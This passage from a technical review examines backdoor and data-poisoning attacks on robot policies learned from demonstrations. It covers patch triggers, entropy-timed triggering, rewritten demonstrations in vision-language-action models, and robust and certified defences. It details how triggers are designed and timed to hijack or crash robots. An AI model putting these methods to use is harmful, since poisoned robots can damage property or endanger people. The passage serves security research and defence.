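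In the grid, by contrast, the robot's cell already determines the expert's move. The mark on the last image would add no information, so a learner might well ignore it. If this explanation is right, clean-label attacks should work better for actions that the scene doesn't clearly determine than for those it does. Kalra and colleagues tested only "gas" as the target, so their results can't confirm this.

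Backdoors are also easier to plant through cloning than through reinforcement learning. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) studied an attacker who could not change a game-playing agent's actions during training. The attacker had to falsify rewards as well as images so that the agent would learn to prefer the target action when the patch appeared. Cloning requires no false rewards because it trains the policy to reproduce every recorded action.

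### Visible and subtle triggers

Kalra and colleagues compared the red square, which is easy to learn but also easy to see, with two subtler patches of the same size. One contained random noise around a medium grey, generated once and reused in every poisoned image. The other was a colour shift that brightened the existing pixels by a fixed amount, so it looked different in different scenes. The table gives control rates with 5% of the "gas" images patched, from one comparison in the paper's main text and another in its appendix.

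| Patch | Control rate, main text | Control rate, appendix | Share of "gas" images needed for near-complete control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.80% | 22.33% | – |
| Red | 96.45% | 97.86% | about 5% |
| Noise | 80.35% | 85.07% | 20–25% |
| Colour shift | not reported | 88.13% | about 20–25% |

For near-complete control, the subtler patches required poisoning about 9% to 12% of the dataset, four or five times as much as the red one. The ordinary driving scores in the main comparison were almost identical, at 841.28 with no patch, 838.99 with red and 836.56 with noise.

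In the row with no patch, the policy still chose "gas" for some test images. If the patches changed nothing in those cases, the red patch switched the action in about 95% of the remaining images and the noise patch in about 72%.

The size of the patch mattered less than its colour or frequency. Kalra and colleagues varied its width from one pixel to the full 96 while poisoning 5% of the "gas" images. Control stopped improving at about five by five pixels, less than 0.3% of the image. With 20% of the "gas" images poisoned, control levelled off at widths of five to ten pixels. An attacker may be able to make up for a patch smaller than this by poisoning more data, since Kiourti and colleagues found that smaller patterns required more poisoning in their games.

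An attacker can also keep the trigger faint in the training data, where people have time to inspect it, and make it bold during the attack. Tsipras and colleagues trained image classifiers with a faint version of their pattern, which was ineffective when added to 1.5% of a class's images but worked at 6% or more. Wherever the faint pattern succeeded in more than 20% of tests, switching to the fully visible one at test time raised the success rate to almost 100%. No one appears to have tried this on a policy cloned from demonstrations.

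When Tsipras and colleagues randomly cropped and mirrored their training images, as is common, a trigger pattern in one corner became almost useless, but copies in all four corners worked even better than before. A developer who randomly crops camera images might weaken the patch in the same way, at least until the attacker adapts.

### What someone inspecting the data could notice

Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, explain why clean-label attacks are considered stealthier than attacks that change labels. Someone reading the poisoned examples can notice a wrong label, such as "harmless" on a hateful message, but in a clean-label attack every label fits its example.

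Even when the actions are correct, the patch itself may still be visible. If the attacker patches scattered frames, a red square will flicker on and off in the corner of the video, and someone watching at full size would probably see it. Kalra and colleagues acknowledge that people and simple colour checks could find the red patch. They consider the noise patch harder to detect, but they base this on how it looks and did not test it with a detector. Unlike the colour shift, the noise patch repeats the same nine pixel values in every poisoned image, so a developer could find the repetition by comparing the corners of the images.

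### Choosing when to show the trigger

A backdoor that controls almost every triggered step may still do little damage, because accelerating for one frame on a straight is harmless. Kalra and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a trigger budget of B = 100 steps per drive, about a tenth of a full-length drive, and compared two ways of spending it. One attacker chose the steps at random. The other used the entropy of the policy's action probabilities,

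H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over the five actions. Entropy is zero when the policy is certain of one action and reaches its maximum, about 1.61, when all five are equally likely. The attacker showed the patch whenever the entropy was below 0.005 and the policy was about to do something other than "gas", and stopped when the budget ran out. An entropy of 0.005 means that the policy gives a single action a probability of about 99.94%.

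The reasoning is that a policy this certain probably has only one appropriate action. In a sharp left bend, for example, the expert nearly always steers left. Making the car accelerate there can carry it off the track and into positions the expert never demonstrated, where it makes further errors.

The table gives the mean scores over 100 drives, with standard errors in brackets.

| Patch | No attack | Random timing | Entropy timing |
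|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 832.74 (12.84) | 794.96 (15.12) | −4,731.69 (1,178.56) |
| Noise | 858.38 (9.31) | 841.96 (8.30) | 577.43 (16.46) |

With random timing, the harm was small enough to be due to chance. The red patch lowered the mean by 38 points, slightly less than twice the standard error of the difference, and the noise patch lowered it by 16. With entropy timing, the noise patch lowered the mean by 281 points, or about a third. This drop is about 15 times the standard error of the difference, far too large to be due to chance.

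In their conclusion, Kalra and colleagues describe the successful strategy as triggering the backdoor "in states of high uncertainty". But the rule they define and test triggers it when entropy is low, which means that the policy is certain. Earlier work also supports the rule rather than the conclusion. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), Lin, Hong and colleagues disturbed the images seen by game-playing agents only when an agent strongly preferred its best action to its worst. In the table-tennis game Pong, this happens when the ball is close to the paddle. Across five games, their attacks reduced the score as much as constant disturbance did, while disturbing only a quarter as many frames.

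### The extreme score for the red patch

The mean of −4,731.69 is hard to interpret because, under the rules in the Farama Foundation's documentation, no score can be lower than about −200. A car that drives far off the track loses 100 points and the drive ends, and over 1,000 frames it loses at most another 100. Kalra and colleagues must have used different rules or let the drives continue. For example, if the program kept running after the car had left the field, the car could have lost another 100 points with each extra frame.

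The standard error is also very large. For 100 drives, it implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of nearly 11,800 points. The reported figures could come from an attack that ruined every drive to very different degrees, or from one that left most drives almost untouched. If 82 drives scored 800 and the other 18 scored −29,900, the mean would be −4,726 and the standard error about 1,180, close to the published values. The number of drives in which the car left the track would measure the damage better. The result for the noise patch is less dramatic but more informative because it doesn't have this problem.

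### How much of the effect comes from entropy

The attacker who timed the patch by entropy had two other advantages over the one who chose steps at random. The entropy attacker never used the patch on a frame where the policy was going to accelerate anyway. This attacker also showed it at every suitable frame until the budget ran out, so the triggers probably came in clusters, while the random attacker's triggers were spread over the whole drive.

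Clustering the triggered steps can make a large difference on its own. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors in simulated robots and compared 20 triggered steps in a row with 20 spaced evenly through a run of 1,000 steps. The table gives the performance loss for their behavioural cloning policies.

| Task | Spaced triggers | Consecutive triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 62.5% | 86.4% |
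| Half-Cheetah (two-legged runner) | 9.8% | 41.3% |
| Walker2D (two-legged walker) | 32.5% | 76.2% |

A robot may recover from one bad action if the next 49 are good, but not from 20 bad ones in a row. To measure how much entropy helps, Kalra and colleagues would have to compare their rule with one that starts at a random moment and adds the trigger to every frame in which the policy does not choose "gas". An attacker could follow this simpler rule knowing only the policy's chosen action, not its probabilities.

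The number of steps an attacker needs also depends on how soon a critical moment arrives. In the game Breakout, where the player loses a life by missing a ball, Kiourti and colleagues showed the patch continuously from a random starting point. When the attacker had not changed the actions during training, the agent lost a life after 26 frames on average. They note that about 20 frames pass between hits of the ball. A well-timed trigger could presumably cause the same miss with far fewer frames.

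### How far the results extend

Kalra and colleagues tested their attack only on one game with five discrete actions, using demonstrations by another program and one small network. Human drivers are less consistent than a trained agent, which could lead the learner to depend more on a reliable patch, but could also leave fewer moments when the policy is nearly certain. With continuous steering and acceleration, an attacker would have to decide which range of values counts as the target action. Kalra and colleagues say that the entropy rule would extend easily to continuous actions, but they did not test this.

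*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) studies backdoors in a small wheeled robot that navigates with a camera and a laser scanner. The robot was trained by reinforcement learning, not cloning. The attacker could change the camera images but not the laser readings, and fixed triggers often failed. A fixed patch that works in Car Racing, where the image is the policy's only input, might be less reliable on such a robot.

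Kalra and colleagues' claim to be the first to study dataset poisoning in imitation learning is too broad. *Divide and Repair* had already tested two ways of corrupting expert demonstrations in 2023, and in 2022 Gong and colleagues had attacked nine methods, including behavioural cloning, by altering 10% of the data. Gong and colleagues described their subject as offline reinforcement learning and falsified rewards as well as actions, but cloning ignores rewards, so their cloned policies learned the backdoor only from patched observations and false actions. Neither paper contradicts Kalra and colleagues' narrower claim to be the first to study clean-label poisoning of behavioural cloning.

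Later work does not always keep the clean-label restriction. The attacker in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) also poisons only the demonstrations and uses a physical trigger outside the robot's task area, but rewrites the recorded actions as well.

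## Backdoors that rewrite robot demonstrations

In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker can trigger only actions that the expert demonstrated. An attacker who also rewrites the recorded actions can teach a robot to do something no honest demonstrator did, such as dropping a part halfway to its tray. Most research on this kind of attack concerns vision-language-action (VLA) models, robot policies that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into actions. Developers often download a VLA model already trained on a large collection of demonstrations, then fine-tune it (train it further) on demonstrations of their own tasks. Some attackers control only the demonstrations used for fine-tuning, while others also control the training and can therefore succeed with far less poisoned data.

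### Disrupting, altering or redirecting a task

*TMT* (2026) shows three attacks on one simulated task, in which the robot should put alphabet soup and tomato sauce in a basket. Under BadVLA, the robot wanders away from the objects when the trigger appears. Under DropVLA, it approaches an object as usual, but its gripper opens at the wrong moment. Under GoBA, it smoothly picks up and carries off a box not mentioned in the instruction.

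Disrupting a task is the easiest of these goals because almost any wrong movement is enough. Changing one action requires a particular mistake at a particular moment. *TrapVLA* (2026) reports that DropVLA's method, which shows the trigger only where the action changes, works well for large errors of position but less well for errors of timing. Redirecting a task requires a whole series of actions to succeed.

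In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder it is to redirect a robot than to make it fail. They tested GoBA and a similar attack, BackdoorVLA, with a poisoned share p of 1%, on four VLA models and four ten-task suites from the Libero benchmark. With GoBA's trigger present, the robots failed at the instructed task in about 80% of runs on average, but completed the attacker's task in only 13%. For BackdoorVLA the figures were 78% and 15.5%. Unpoisoned models failed in about 13% of runs with the trigger present, so the poisoning caused most of the failures.

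The robots nearly always moved towards the trigger object, but then failed later. When Huang and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT, a version of the open-source model OpenVLA that predicts chunks of continuous actions, in the Libero-Spatial suite, half of all GoBA runs failed between lifting the object and releasing it, and 45% of BackdoorVLA runs failed between releasing the object and placing it stably.

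Compounding error is a likely reason, because only the few poisoned demonstrations show the robot carrying the trigger object. Such errors make it easier for an attacker to cause failure but harder to get the robot to finish a different task. If the task has five stages and the robot succeeds at each 90% of the time, it completes all five only 59% of the time. A completion rate of 86% requires about 97% success at each stage.

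Clean data also interferes with learning the attacker's task. Huang and colleagues found that during ordinary training on the mixed data, updates from clean and poisoned demonstrations conflicted 68% of the time. When 99% of demonstrations are clean, the clean updates usually outweigh the poisoned ones.

### Attackers who control only the demonstrations

The attacker in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* needs the least access. With p = 0.1, the attacker modifies five demonstrations, adding a common workshop object outside the task area and rewriting only one stretch of the movement. If that stretch made up a fifth of each demonstration, about 2% of all state-action pairs would be false. In the illustrated runs, the robot drops a screw or some solder wire while lifting it.

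The attacker doesn't need access to the learner, but does need to know what the arm can do. Industrial controllers limit joint positions, speeds and forces, and may cut short a movement that exceeds those limits, so the false movement has to stay within them.

The researchers trained policies on the poisoned demonstrations and ran each policy ten times without the trigger and ten times with it, on two commercial robot arms.

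| Arm | Task | Correct runs without the trigger | Attacker's behaviour with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC | Colour sorting | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| FANUC | Machinery boxing | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| xArm | Colour sorting | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| xArm | Machinery boxing | 9/10 | 8/10 |

In total, the attack worked in 36 of 40 runs, and the robots did their normal task in 37 of 40 runs without the trigger. The individual figures are imprecise, because an attack that works only 70% of the time would still succeed in at least nine of ten runs about 15% of the time. The study doesn't report results for unpoisoned policies, so it doesn't show whether the poisoning caused the three failures.

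Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, also assume an attacker who can change only the data, but their trigger is the arm's starting posture instead of an object. The attacker alters the starting posture in 10% of the demonstrations and reverses their actions, aiming only to make the robot fail when someone later starts it in that posture. The trigger needs to appear only once, at the start of a task, but setting it requires physical access to the robot, which Guo and colleagues suggest a dishonest maintenance technician might have.

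The attacker tests candidate postures on a substitute model to find one that is unobtrusive but effective. The choice of substitute hardly affects the result. With five different substitutes, the attack succeeded 89% to 90% of the time against each of three target models.

Guo and colleagues tested the attack on five policies and five real tasks, such as opening a drawer and inserting a peg, with 100 demonstrations per task. The attack succeeded 89.5% to 98.3% of the time, and task success without the trigger fell by at most 3.7 percentage points. BadVLA, which uses a visible trigger, succeeded only 54% to 76% of the time in the same tests. In simulation, where lighting and camera angles don't vary as they do on a real robot, the two attacks did about equally well.

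Some of the simulation figures are hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues define attack success as the share of triggered runs in which the attack makes the robot fail. On the longest tasks, one policy failed in 51.7% of runs without the trigger, but the attack success rate against it was 45.7%. Either the trigger made failure slightly less common, or the rate excludes some failures.

Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, introduced GoBA, an attack that uses only poisoned demonstrations to redirect a robot to a task the attacker chooses. They point out that most earlier attacks on VLA models required white-box access and only made the robot fail. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) classes GoBA as a black-box attack because the attacker doesn't need the model's parameters once the robot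 is in use.

BackdoorVLA is harder to classify because its method requires control of only the data, but its published results assume a favourable length of training. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put an object in the scene, added a phrase to the instruction and replaced the recorded actions with those of another task. They then trained with the usual cloning loss on a mix of clean and poisoned demonstrations. A data-only attacker could poison the demonstrations in the same way and leave the training to the developer. But Li and colleagues chose the length of training partly for its effect on the attack, whose success rose and then fell as training went on. A data-only attacker couldn't choose when training stopped.

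Li and colleagues poisoned 4% of the demonstrations, or two of the 50 for each task. The robots carried out the attacker's task in 75% of triggered runs with OpenVLA, 52% with SpatialVLA and 48% with π0-fast. Averaged over the three models, the attack's success rate was about 80% on the suite where tasks differ in their objects, but 28% on the suite of longer tasks. The effect of poisoning more demonstrations depended on the model and the suite. With OpenVLA, the success rate on the long tasks rose from 8% at 2% poisoning to 19% at 4% and 49% at 10%, while on the object suite it rose from 92% to 100% and then fell to 85%. With π0-fast, the success rate on the object suite rose from 21% at 2% poisoning to 81% at 10%, but on the long tasks it fell from 44% to 40%.

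These results are much higher than those Huang and colleagues obtained with the same attack. On OpenVLA, BackdoorVLA averaged 61% at p = 2% in the first study and 11% at p = 1% in theirs. The smaller share may matter more than it seems. With 50 demonstrations per task, 2% is one poisoned demonstration for every task, while 1% would leave half the tasks without any.

The tasks also differed. Li and colleagues took the attacker's actions from the benchmark, so the robot may already have learned much of what it needed from the clean data. Huang and colleagues required the robot to pick up the trigger object and put it on a plate, which it could learn only from poisoned demonstrations. An attacker probably needs fewer demonstrations to make a robot switch to a task it already knows than to teach it a new one.

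On a real Franka arm, BackdoorVLA completed the attacker's task in 50% of triggered runs, and the robot completed its normal task in 60% of runs without the trigger. Li and colleagues also tested TabVLA, by Xu, Zheng and colleagues, which makes the gripper open when the trigger appears. It succeeded 88% to 95% of the time in simulation, depending on the kind of trigger, but only 20% of the time on the real arm. Li and colleagues counted TabVLA as successful only if the arm stayed still throughout the run, so a robot that dropped its load and then kept moving may have counted as a failure. The lower success rate on the real arm therefore doesn't show that dropping an object is harder than carrying out a whole task.

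### Attackers who also control the training

*BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that pays an outside provider to train its robot. A dishonest provider can add data, change the loss function and control the training procedure. Zhou and colleagues call this attacker white-box because the provider has the model's architecture and parameters.

BadVLA plants a backdoor without rewriting any actions. The attacker first retrains the part of the model that processes images, so that an image with the trigger produces a very different internal representation from the same image without it. The attacker then freezes that part and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations alone. Because this training never includes the representations that the trigger produces, the robot acts erratically when the trigger appears. The attacker can disrupt a task this way but can't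 control what the robot does instead.

In tests on OpenVLA with three triggers and four Libero suites, the robot succeeded in 93% to 100% of runs without the trigger and at most 5% with it. These results are of little use for estimating how much data an attacker would have to poison, because most of the attack takes place in the training procedure.

*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines false actions with a modified training loss. The attacker fine-tunes an open model, then publishes the result as an improved version. The target, π0, produces a movement by refining random noise step by step. The attacker trains the model to begin this process in the wrong direction when the trigger is present. An extra term in the loss keeps the false movements at roughly normal speed. Without it, the robot's hand reached about three times its usual top speed in one test, which a simple speed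 limit could catch.

An and colleagues poisoned five of the 50 demonstrations for each task, the same 10% share as in the industrial-arm study. When the trigger was an ordinary object in an unusual state or a detail of the background, the robot failed in 58% to 100% of runs. Without a trigger, its success rate stayed within about six percentage points of the original model's. They also adapted BadVLA to π0, where it caused failure in as few as 11% of runs with these subtle triggers. They suggest this is because BadVLA has to separate images that the model has learned to treat as nearly the same, such as an upright cup and an upside-down one.

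An and colleagues decided against putting the trigger in the instruction because extra words had little effect on π0. However, they tested this on a clean model, which had not been trained to respond to such words. When Li and colleagues trained models to respond to a trigger phrase, the phrase redirected the robot in 67% of runs, compared with 46% for an object alone. The phrase worked better than the object even on π0-fast, a relative of π0.

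Huang and colleagues' attack used the smallest share of poisoned data of any of these attacks. At p = 1%, OpenVLA-OFT completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of triggered runs in Libero-Spatial and its normal task in 95.2% of runs without the trigger. The best earlier attack at the same share, BackdoorVLA, had an attack success rate of 14.8%. The new attack's success rate averaged 78.2% across the four models and four suites.

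This attacker tunes the model as well as the data, so the low share doesn't measure how much poisoned data an attack through data alone would need. The attacker uses the model's parameters to adjust the appearance, size and position of a simulated trigger object, so that the model associates it more strongly with the target task. The attacker then trains on clean and poisoned demonstrations in separate sets of added parameters, so that training on clean data can't simply overwrite what the model learned from the poisoned data, and merges both sets into a single model. Someone who only uploaded 1% of a dataset couldn't do this separate training or merging.

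Huang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see how much each one contributed. The table gives their results for OpenVLA-OFT in Libero-Spatial, all at p = 1%.

| Trigger object | Training | Clean success | Target success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | BackdoorVLA's ordinary mixed training | 91.6% | 14.8% |
| Not optimised | Attacker's full procedure | 95.2% | 20.4% |
| Optimised | Clean and poisoned updates share the same parameters | 89.2% | 68.8% |
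| Optimised | Attacker's full procedure | 95.2% | 86.4% |

Most of the gain came from the optimised trigger, and control of the training added little without it. An intermediate attacker could therefore design the trigger on a public copy of the model and then only contribute demonstrations. The third row suggests that such an attack might work well, but doesn't establish it, because Huang and colleagues optimised the trigger on the model they then attacked and may have kept some of the attacker's extra training objectives in that test. They also did not try the attack on a developer who trained independently.

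They also tested the full method on a real arm with four tasks, each with 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones. With the trigger present, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 runs and failed its instructed task in 72. The failure count overstates the attack's effect, because the robot also failed in 32 of 80 runs without the trigger. The 46 completed tasks are better evidence, since a robot is unlikely to put the wrong cup on a plate by accident.

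An attacker who can alter the trained model may not need poisoned demonstrations. *FlipVLA* (2026) plants a backdoor by changing 68 of the model's bits. In 400 simulated runs with the trigger, the robot's success rate fell from 95% to 7.5%, and its success rate without the trigger changed by less than one percentage point.

### Does plain data poisoning work?

Zhou, Tie and colleagues concluded that poisoning the data alone doesn't work. As a comparison for BadVLA, they added a fixed trigger to some images, paired those images with random actions, and trained OpenVLA on the mixture in the ordinary way. The robot then failed in every run, with or without the trigger. Later data-only attacks on the same model worked, so the model itself can't explain this result.

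One difference is the measure. *BadVLA* defines attack success as

(share of success lost with the trigger) × (share of success kept without it).

The robot lost all its success with the trigger, so the first factor was 1. It also kept none without the trigger, so the second factor and the product were both 0. The poisoning had badly damaged the robot's performance but had not produced a hidden backdoor. An and colleagues count every failure with the trigger present, so by their measure the attack would have scored 100%.

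The choice of false actions matters too. Guo and colleagues compared random actions with reversed ones on SmolVLA, a small VLA model, and found the reversed ones better in every respect. They argue that a model can't learn a consistent response from random actions and treats them as outliers. The table shows their results beside the others, with each figure averaged over several tasks.

| Poisoned demonstrations | Model | p | Clean success | Result with the trigger |
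|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions (*BadVLA*'s comparison) | OpenVLA | not stated | 0% | 100% of runs failed |
| Random actions (Guo and colleagues) | SmolVLA | 10% | 75% | 71% attack success (disruption) |
| Reversed actions (Guo and colleagues) | SmolVLA | 10% | 91% | 90% attack success (disruption) |
| Another task's actions (Li and colleagues) | OpenVLA | 4% | 88% | 75% completed the attacker's task |
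| GoBA (Huang and colleagues' test) | OpenVLA | 1% | 69% | 94% failed the instructed task, 8% completed the attacker's |

Random actions explain only part of the collapse that Zhou, Tie and colleagues saw, since SmolVLA still succeeded in 75% of clean runs when 10% of its demonstrations contained random actions. A much larger share of poisoned demonstrations or a problem with the training could explain the rest. Either way, their result is evidence against one crude kind of data poisoning and doesn't show that attackers need to control the training.

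The share of demonstrations an attacker must poison depends on the goal. A data-only attacker who uses consistent false actions can disrupt a task by poisoning as little as 1% of the demonstrations. In the last row of the table, though, clean success was about seven points below the published figure for the unpoisoned model. Changing one action worked with 10% of the demonstrations poisoned in the industrial-arm study, which didn't test a smaller share. Redirecting a whole task worked about half the time or better with 4% poisoned, but rarely with 1% unless the attacker also had access to the model.

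### What a developer could notice

A rewritten demonstration is easier to recognise than a clean-label one because it usually fails at the task it is meant to teach. If the instruction is to put a bowl on a plate but the robot carries off a cup, anyone who watches the recording will see the mismatch. In the experiments at p = 1%, a suite of 500 demonstrations would contain only about five such recordings, so a developer who watched a random 50 would miss all of them almost 60% of the time. An automatic check of whether each demonstration achieved its stated goal could find them all.

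The reversed actions in Guo and colleagues' attack would also contradict the recorded movement. The attacker could avoid this by altering the video and later joint positions to match, or by performing the false demonstration on a real robot, but the demonstration would still fail at its stated task.

None of these checks helps a developer who downloads a finished model from the attacker, because the developer does not have the poisoned demonstrations to examine. Ordinary tests would probably not raise suspicion either, since most of the successful attacks kept performance within a few points of normal when the trigger was absent.

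## How much corrupted data a robust learner can tolerate

A robust learner tries to recover the expert's behaviour from partly false data without knowing which part is false. In the corruption model of Liu and colleagues, the attacker can replace the chosen state-action pairs with anything, as long as the share c of samples replaced stays below one half.

### Why one half is the limit

Suppose an expert always moves right in a certain cell, and an attacker changes half of those records to "down". In another task, the expert always moves down in that cell, and the attacker changes half the records to "right". Both datasets contain equal numbers of each action, so a learner must return the same policy for both, and that policy is badly wrong for at least one expert. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) make the same point about estimation in general, noting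 that when half the data are fake, the fake half can be a shifted copy of the real half.

Corrupting less than half the data still causes an error that more data can't remove. With c = 0.1, an attacker can turn both the data from an expert who always moves right and the data from one who moves right 80% of the time into 90% "right" and 10% "down". Any estimate of how often the expert moves right is then off by at least ten percentage points for one of the two experts.

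The limit also applies within each state unless the learner can infer the right action from other states, so rarely visited states are the easiest to corrupt.

A learner needs outside information to tolerate corruption in more than half of its data. Charikar and colleagues show that a learner can often return a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate, even when most of the data are false. The learner can then use a small set of verified data to choose the right answer. The number of verified points it needs grows only with log m, where m is the number of answers on the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms listed only rough answers, so the chosen answer was rough too. Pandian and Baheri's clean reference set is outside information of this kind.

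Without such information, a learner follows the majority. *RoDiF* (2026) fine-tunes robot policies on people's preferences between pairs of behaviours and reverses some of the preference labels. When more than half of the labels in a pushing task were wrong, the robot switched to the behaviour people had rejected.

### Robust Behavior Cloning

Ordinary cloning minimises the average loss, which a few extreme values can dominate. Liu and colleagues' method, Robust Behavior Cloning, uses a median of means instead. Suppose eight samples each have a loss of 1 and a ninth, corrupted sample has a loss of 100. The overall mean is 12. If we split the samples into three batches of three, the batch means are 1, 1 and 34, and their median is 1.

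The method trains two policies, π and a rival π′, to solve

min over π, max over π′, of the median over batches j of [ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′)],

where ℓⱼ is the mean cloning loss on batch j. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Divide all the state-action pairs at random into batches of size b.
2. On each batch, subtract the rival's loss from the policy's loss.
3. Select the batch with the median difference.
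4. Using that batch alone, adjust π to reduce the difference and π′ to increase it.

On clean batches, the expert's policy is the strongest rival policy, so π must be close to the expert to keep the difference small. Liu and colleagues say that minimising the median loss of a single policy can also work in practice, but the version with a rival is easier to analyse.

The batches have to be small. If a dataset has N pairs, cN of them are corrupt, and each can spoil only one batch. There are N/b batches, so the spoiled share is at most

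cN ÷ (N/b) = c·b.

Liu and colleagues require b ≤ 1/(3c), which keeps the share of spoiled batches to one third or less. The median then stays between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the clean batches, even if every spoiled batch has an extreme value in the same direction.

For example, 30,000 pairs with c = 0.1 include 3,000 corrupt ones. With b = 3 there are 10,000 batches, and at most 30% of them contain a corrupt pair. With b = 10 there are only 3,000 batches, so every batch could contain a corrupt pair. Even a random split would on average put at least one corrupt pair in 65% of the batches of ten, a majority, compared with 27% of the batches of three.

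Because a batch must contain at least one pair, the rule b ≤ 1/(3c) also limits c to at most one third, although Liu and colleagues state their theorem for any c below one half. At c = 0.2, the rule already requires batches of a single pair.

Guarantees for median-of-means estimators get weaker as the share of corrupted batches grows. *Sparsity Is Necessary* (2026), which applies such an estimator to logs from AI agents, proves an error bound proportional to 1/(1 − 2s), where s is the share of corrupted batches. This factor is 2.5 at s = 0.3 and 50 at s = 0.49.

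### What the error bound says

Liu and colleagues measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. They prove that, averaged over the states the expert visits, the squared distance between the learned policy and the expert's is at most of the order of

log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ.

Here |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and δ sets how likely the bound is to fail. The loss in return is at most on the order of the square root of this sum, divided by (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor.

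The proof assumes that the set of policies is finite and contains the expert's policy. The first term is the same as for ordinary cloning on clean data, and it shrinks as N grows. τ is the value of the median objective at the end of training, and it has two parts. One is of order 1/b, which is proportional to c when the batches are as large as the rule allows. The other is the error that remains because training did not find the best solution. This error is not guaranteed to be small, because the problem is not convex.

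Liu and colleagues suggest that a low final value of the objective certifies that the policy is good. This holds only if training has found the strongest rival, since a weak rival also makes the value low.

The bound is too loose to predict performance. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100, but the bound multiplies the square root by 10,000. Ignoring its unspecified constant, the bound rules out a total loss of return only if the sum under the square root is below 0.0001. The assumption of a finite set causes a similar problem. The networks in the experiments have about half a million parameters, and at 32 bits each, the first term alone is about 190 for 60,000 samples, while a squared distance cannot exceed 1. The theorem gives a reason to expect a median to help, but only experiments can show how much corruption a given robot can tolerate.

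### Results on simulated robots

Liu and colleagues trained policies on 60,000 state-action pairs from four simulated robots and corrupted up to 20% of the pairs. They either set the false actions to the limits of the permitted range or drew them at random within it. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, Robust Behavior Cloning performed nearly as well at 20% corruption as ordinary cloning did on clean data. Ordinary cloning did far worse when trained on the corrupted data. The results on Walker2D, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant were similar.

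When Liu and colleagues increased a dataset with 15% corruption from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs, the extra data didn't help ordinary cloning, which stayed below the expert's level. The robust version stayed close to cloning's performance on clean data of the same size, but it took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long to reach 95% of the expert's performance.

These attacks were much weaker than the definition allows, because Liu and colleagues chose both the pairs and the false actions at random. An attacker can corrupt less than 20% of the pairs and still make most of the opening steps false, as in LunarLander. The median gives little protection against this. If the opening steps make up 30% of the data and each batch is a single pair, 70% of the batches contain no opening step. On those batches, a policy that copies the expert throughout has the same loss as one that copies the attacker only at the start,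 so the median difference in loss is zero.

Other robust methods reweight the data instead of taking a median. In *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (2021), Hussein, Petrik and colleagues weight each demonstration and try to exclude adversarial ones during training. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) gives less weight to recorded actions whose consequences are hard to tell apart from those of other actions. Under a combination of noisy actions, truncated trajectories and wrong labels, the success rate of ordinary fine-tuning fell by 12.9 percentage points on Libero and 17.8 on RoboCasa, a benchmark of kitchen tasks. With reweighting, it fell by 6.8 and 9.8. The corruption resembled accidental errors, and no attacker adapted it to the defence.

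### Why this does not settle backdoors

Liu and colleagues' bound averages over the states the expert visits. An honest expert never sees the attacker's trigger, so states containing it have no weight in the average. A policy could match the expert exactly in every other state, satisfy the bound, and still do whatever the attacker wants when the trigger appears.

Clean-label poisoning is also harder for a median to filter out, because the recorded actions are correct and the poisoned pairs don't have unusually high losses. In the attack by Kalra and colleagues, 2.31% of the images carried the patch. The batch rule would allow batches of up to 14, and about 28% of batches that size would contain a patched image. A policy without the backdoor and one that differs from it only on patched images would have equal losses on the other 72% of batches, so the median objective doesn't favor either.

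That removes ordinary cloning's incentive to learn the backdoor, but the policy can still learn it. Early in training, neither π nor π′ responds to the patch, so the median batch would probably be about as likely as any other to contain a patched image, and the update would train on any it contained. Rewritten actions may be easier to exclude, since they conflict with what the policy has learned from honest demonstrations. No one appears to have tested Robust Behavior Cloning against either kind of trigger, so all of this is inferred from how the method works.

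### Certified robustness

A certified defence guarantees that no attack below a stated size can change a result. *COPA* (2022) provides this guarantee for offline reinforcement learning by using voting. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to one of k groups, the developer trains a separate policy on each group, and the policies vote on every action. Adding or removing one trajectory affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote. If 40 of 50 policies vote "right" and 10 vote "down", an attacker who adds or removes 14 trajectories can at most narrow the vote to 26 against 24, and "right" still wins.

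Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit any single record's influence on the result. They train 50 policies this way and certify the action in a given state and the expected return. If returns lie between 0 and some maximum, the expected return after poisoning is at least about e^(−κ) times the clean one, where κ grows with the number of changed records. A κ of 0.69 guarantees about half of the clean return.

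The table gives their results for two video games at noise levels where the clean scores roughly match COPA's. The tolerated number is how many trajectories an attacker could change without altering the chosen action, averaged over the steps of play.

| Game (trajectories in the dataset) | Method | Clean score | Trajectories tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (976) | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway (976) | Liu, Cullen and colleagues | 16.6 | 58.7 |
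| Breakout (3,648) | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout (3,648) | Liu, Cullen and colleagues | 320.8 | 7.6 |

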